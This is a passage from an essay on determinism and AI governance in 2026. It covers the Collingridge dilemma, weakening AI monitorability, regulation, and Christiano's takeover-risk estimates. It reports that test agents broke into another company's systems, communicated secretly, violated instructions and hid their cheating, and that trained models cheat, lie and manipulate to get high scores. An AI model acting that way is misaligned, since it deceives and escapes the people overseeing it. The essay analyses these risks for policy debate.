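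He replied that people who want to shape history need a realistic picture of what they can change, because the system sometimes fully counteracts their efforts. He would rather they work where they can have a large and lasting effect.

The complaint and the reply can both be right, because talk of inevitability can discourage people from acting and some things are hard to change. But Dafoe's advice depends on how well we know which things those are. Many of the people who offer that knowledge work for AI companies, as he does. Eisikovits points out that such companies make money from AI's adoption and so benefit when the public thinks it is inevitable.

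The two errors also differ in how easily people can discover them. Citizens who try to change something and fail at least find out that it was hard, while those who wrongly believe they can't change it will never try, and so may never learn that they could have. This is a reason to try occasionally to change what seems fixed, though a movement that spends ten years on a hopeless demand may miss one it could have won.

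Eisikovits gives smartphones and social media as an example of people finding out late. Over about fifteen years, Americans came to treat them as a fact of life. Then evidence emerged that they harmed teenagers' mental health, and school districts across the country began to ban phones.

### Acting early and acting late

By the time of those bans, a generation of children had grown up with the phones. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge explained why regulation so often comes this late, and other scholars named the problem the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people could change it fairly cheaply, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. Once they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Lynn White's chimney is an example, since he doubted that anyone could have judged its harms before it was too late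 to undo them.

The dilemma is a serious objection to voluntarism because it applies even when everyone is willing to act. A united and well-meaning parliament would still know too little at first and find the technology hard to change later.

Dafoe described both sides of the dilemma in the interview without naming it. He said people find it extremely hard to foresee a technology's direct effects, let alone the further inventions it will lead to, and that once they have invested money and expertise, it is harder to change course. He suggested asking, before any large investment in infrastructure, whether it will close off other choices.

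He thinks ignorance also limits differential technological development. To steer this way, somebody has to find two workable next steps, at least one of which nobody is pursuing, and predict where each would lead. Even finding the steps is hard, because anyone who could reliably spot the next workable technology could build a very good business on it.

But early action doesn't always require much foresight. Dafoe's example is the seat belt. Inventors could have designed it before the car, sparing drivers a wait of decades, because anyone could foresee that a fast vehicle might crash. They didn't need to predict suburbs or traffic jams. Similarly, the ability to switch off an AI system, or to find out what it has done, may be useful whatever AI turns out to do.

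AI could also shorten the time between when it is too early to govern a technology and when it is too late. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic to measure how fast its AI development was accelerating. If the pace doubled, the company would make as much progress in those 11 weeks as it used to make in 22. An inspection that took as long as before would then be further out of date when it was finished.

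Secrecy makes the delay worse. Inc. Russia, summarising the letter from de Zoete and Burnikell, reports that companies increasingly use their most powerful models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some. Governments may then learn about new abilities only after companies have come to rely on them.

### Can people assume that they will stay in control?

Narayanan and Kapoor think people can keep control of AI without drastic policies. Evidence from 2026 suggests that catastrophe was unlikely that summer, but gives less reason for confidence about later systems.

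In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's judgement that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it.

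Safety of this kind doesn't last if capabilities grow, just as a low garden fence that keeps in a two-year-old won't keep in the same child at ten. Anthropic's models are quickly becoming more capable, though outsiders can't fully check how quickly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors.

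Monitoring is also becoming less dependable. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before their release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that help people catch a misbehaving system are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) adds that developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will behave as intended, and mentions an incident during the institute's testing.

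De Zoete and Burnikell explain in their letter why supervision might get even harder. As Inc. Russia summarises it, Claude did most of the work on 26 percent of Anthropic's research tasks in August 2026, under human supervision, compared with less than 1 percent in February. At OpenAI, the average researcher was managing almost six eight-hour days of agents' work every day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. If AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to let other AI systems check them. Any errors those systems miss could then affect the next generation of models.

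The directors admit they don't know when or how much AI development will speed up. Companies might run short of computing power or training data, and AI systems might remain poor at interpreting ambiguous results. Many of the letter's figures also come from the companies themselves.

None of this proves that people will lose control. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the tests are working, because they found the weaknesses before a disaster exposed them. They could also point out that their own controls include limiting what a system can reach, which would help even if nobody could read its reasoning. But all these controls take continual work, and the work seems to be getting harder. Humans may govern AI today, but that isn't evidence that they will govern much more capable systems.

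### The rules at the end of 2026

So far, human control of AI depends heavily on what companies agree to. According to Mother Jones, requirements for independent audits are slowly developing in the United States through state laws, agreements with the White House and arguments in Congress. Meanwhile, evaluators such as METR see only what companies allow. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, though Amodei says Anthropic wanted the law to be stronger.

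Scripps News reports that President Trump's administration has encouraged companies to police themselves. Trump posted in September that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". According to the Associated Press, he dismisses the need for international guardrails and treats winning the AI race against China as a top priority.

Anthropic has circulated a draft bill in Congress. Calvin complains that it would override significant parts of state law and make it extremely hard for the federal government to block a dangerous system. Thezvi thinks it is not clearly better than passing nothing. Amodei agreed that the company could have handled the bill better. In a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed principles for legislation, including audits, independent evaluators and measures to manage the pace of development.

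Burnham wants G20 leaders to sign a "Manchester Compact" based on his four guardrails. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* dates their summit to 27–28 November 2027. The institute's letter warned that AI-assisted research could greatly accelerate progress during 2027, so the leaders might sign only after the acceleration had begun. Burnham acknowledged that the world couldn't wait for the summit. The institute is drafting standards in the meantime, but they will be voluntary. Developers still decide how much risk is acceptable, and outsiders often can't check whether they stay within that limit.

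Britain is acting faster on a danger that has already caused harm. In November, a cyberattack forced its welfare ministry to take some services offline, and Burnham said the attackers had used AI tools. His government promised to pass a bill that requires essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, and to review whether the rules should also cover government services. We would expect this from the Collingridge dilemma, since a government finds it easier to legislate once it can see the harm.

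### AI agency and catastrophe without determinism

The computer scientist Paul Christiano believes in AI agency and catastrophic risk but still thinks the outcome depends on people. He helped invent one of the main techniques for training chatbots, later led safety work at the American government's AI institute, and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) republishes three public lectures he gave in November 2026. In them, he argued that there could soon be billions of AI agents that outperform the best humans at almost everything. He also said that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them.

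Christiano thinks out-of-control agents could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027, and might succeed. If people built AI as fast and as easily as they could, he would put the chance of an AI takeover at about 50%. He hopes for better, but thinks the risk would remain exceptionally high even with realistic policies. He says people should probably slow down now, until they have the security and governance to stop later when it matters most. He also proposes shared safety standards and international coordination.

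This argument doesn't require the autonomy claim. Christiano bases his estimate on a particular way of building AI, and he asks people to choose another. He thinks a slowdown could help, so he isn't a fatalist. He isn't much of a voluntarist either, because he thinks people would find it hard to "just shut it down" once AI systems had advantages in hacking, persuasion, robotics and weapons. That difficulty is his reason for acting earlier.

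He makes a very strong claim about how much AI will shape society. If making such a claim is enough to make someone a technological determinist, he is one, but so are many of his critics. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to matter as much as electricity, also think it will shape society.

People can also expect AI to do great damage while doubting that it acts for itself. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, by two longtime critics of environmental predictions of doom, discusses an incident in which agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents communicated secretly, violated instructions and covered up their cheating. Christiano thinks they followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, though they had no ambition to take over and did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*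 finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, but adds that software "need not be autonomous" to do terrible damage, and that governments and criminals could use it to do so.

A critic could answer that Christiano has only postponed determinism. In his account, people can choose freely until they build something that can overpower them, after which its goals determine what happens and human laws and institutions matter little. A historian who believes that society always shapes what a technology does would reject the claim about what happens afterwards. But Christiano's account still treats the decision to build the technology as a real choice. Someone who borrows far more than he can repay chose freely to sign the contract, even if he has few choices afterwards. Whether AI could put people in that position depends on what the systems can do and how well people can contain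 them.

The word "exceptionally" gives critics a better objection. Suppose the chance of takeover were 50 percent with no new policy and 40 percent under the best policy that governments would realistically adopt. That ten-point reduction would justify an enormous effort. But if the best realistic policy left the risk at 49.9 percent, Christiano's position would be hard to tell from fatalism in practice. He therefore needs to show that the policies he recommends would work and that governments could be persuaded to adopt them.

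Listeners may also hear fatalism that the speaker didn't intend. Mother Jones quotes Daniel Kokotajlo as saying that "it seems like the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all". Kokotajlo has published a plan for preventing that, so he presumably meant that it will happen unless somebody acts. The quoted sentence leaves out that condition, so someone who hadn't heard of the plan could reasonably conclude that it was too late to do anything. Christiano's coin flip is less likely to mislead people this way, because he states his assumptions.
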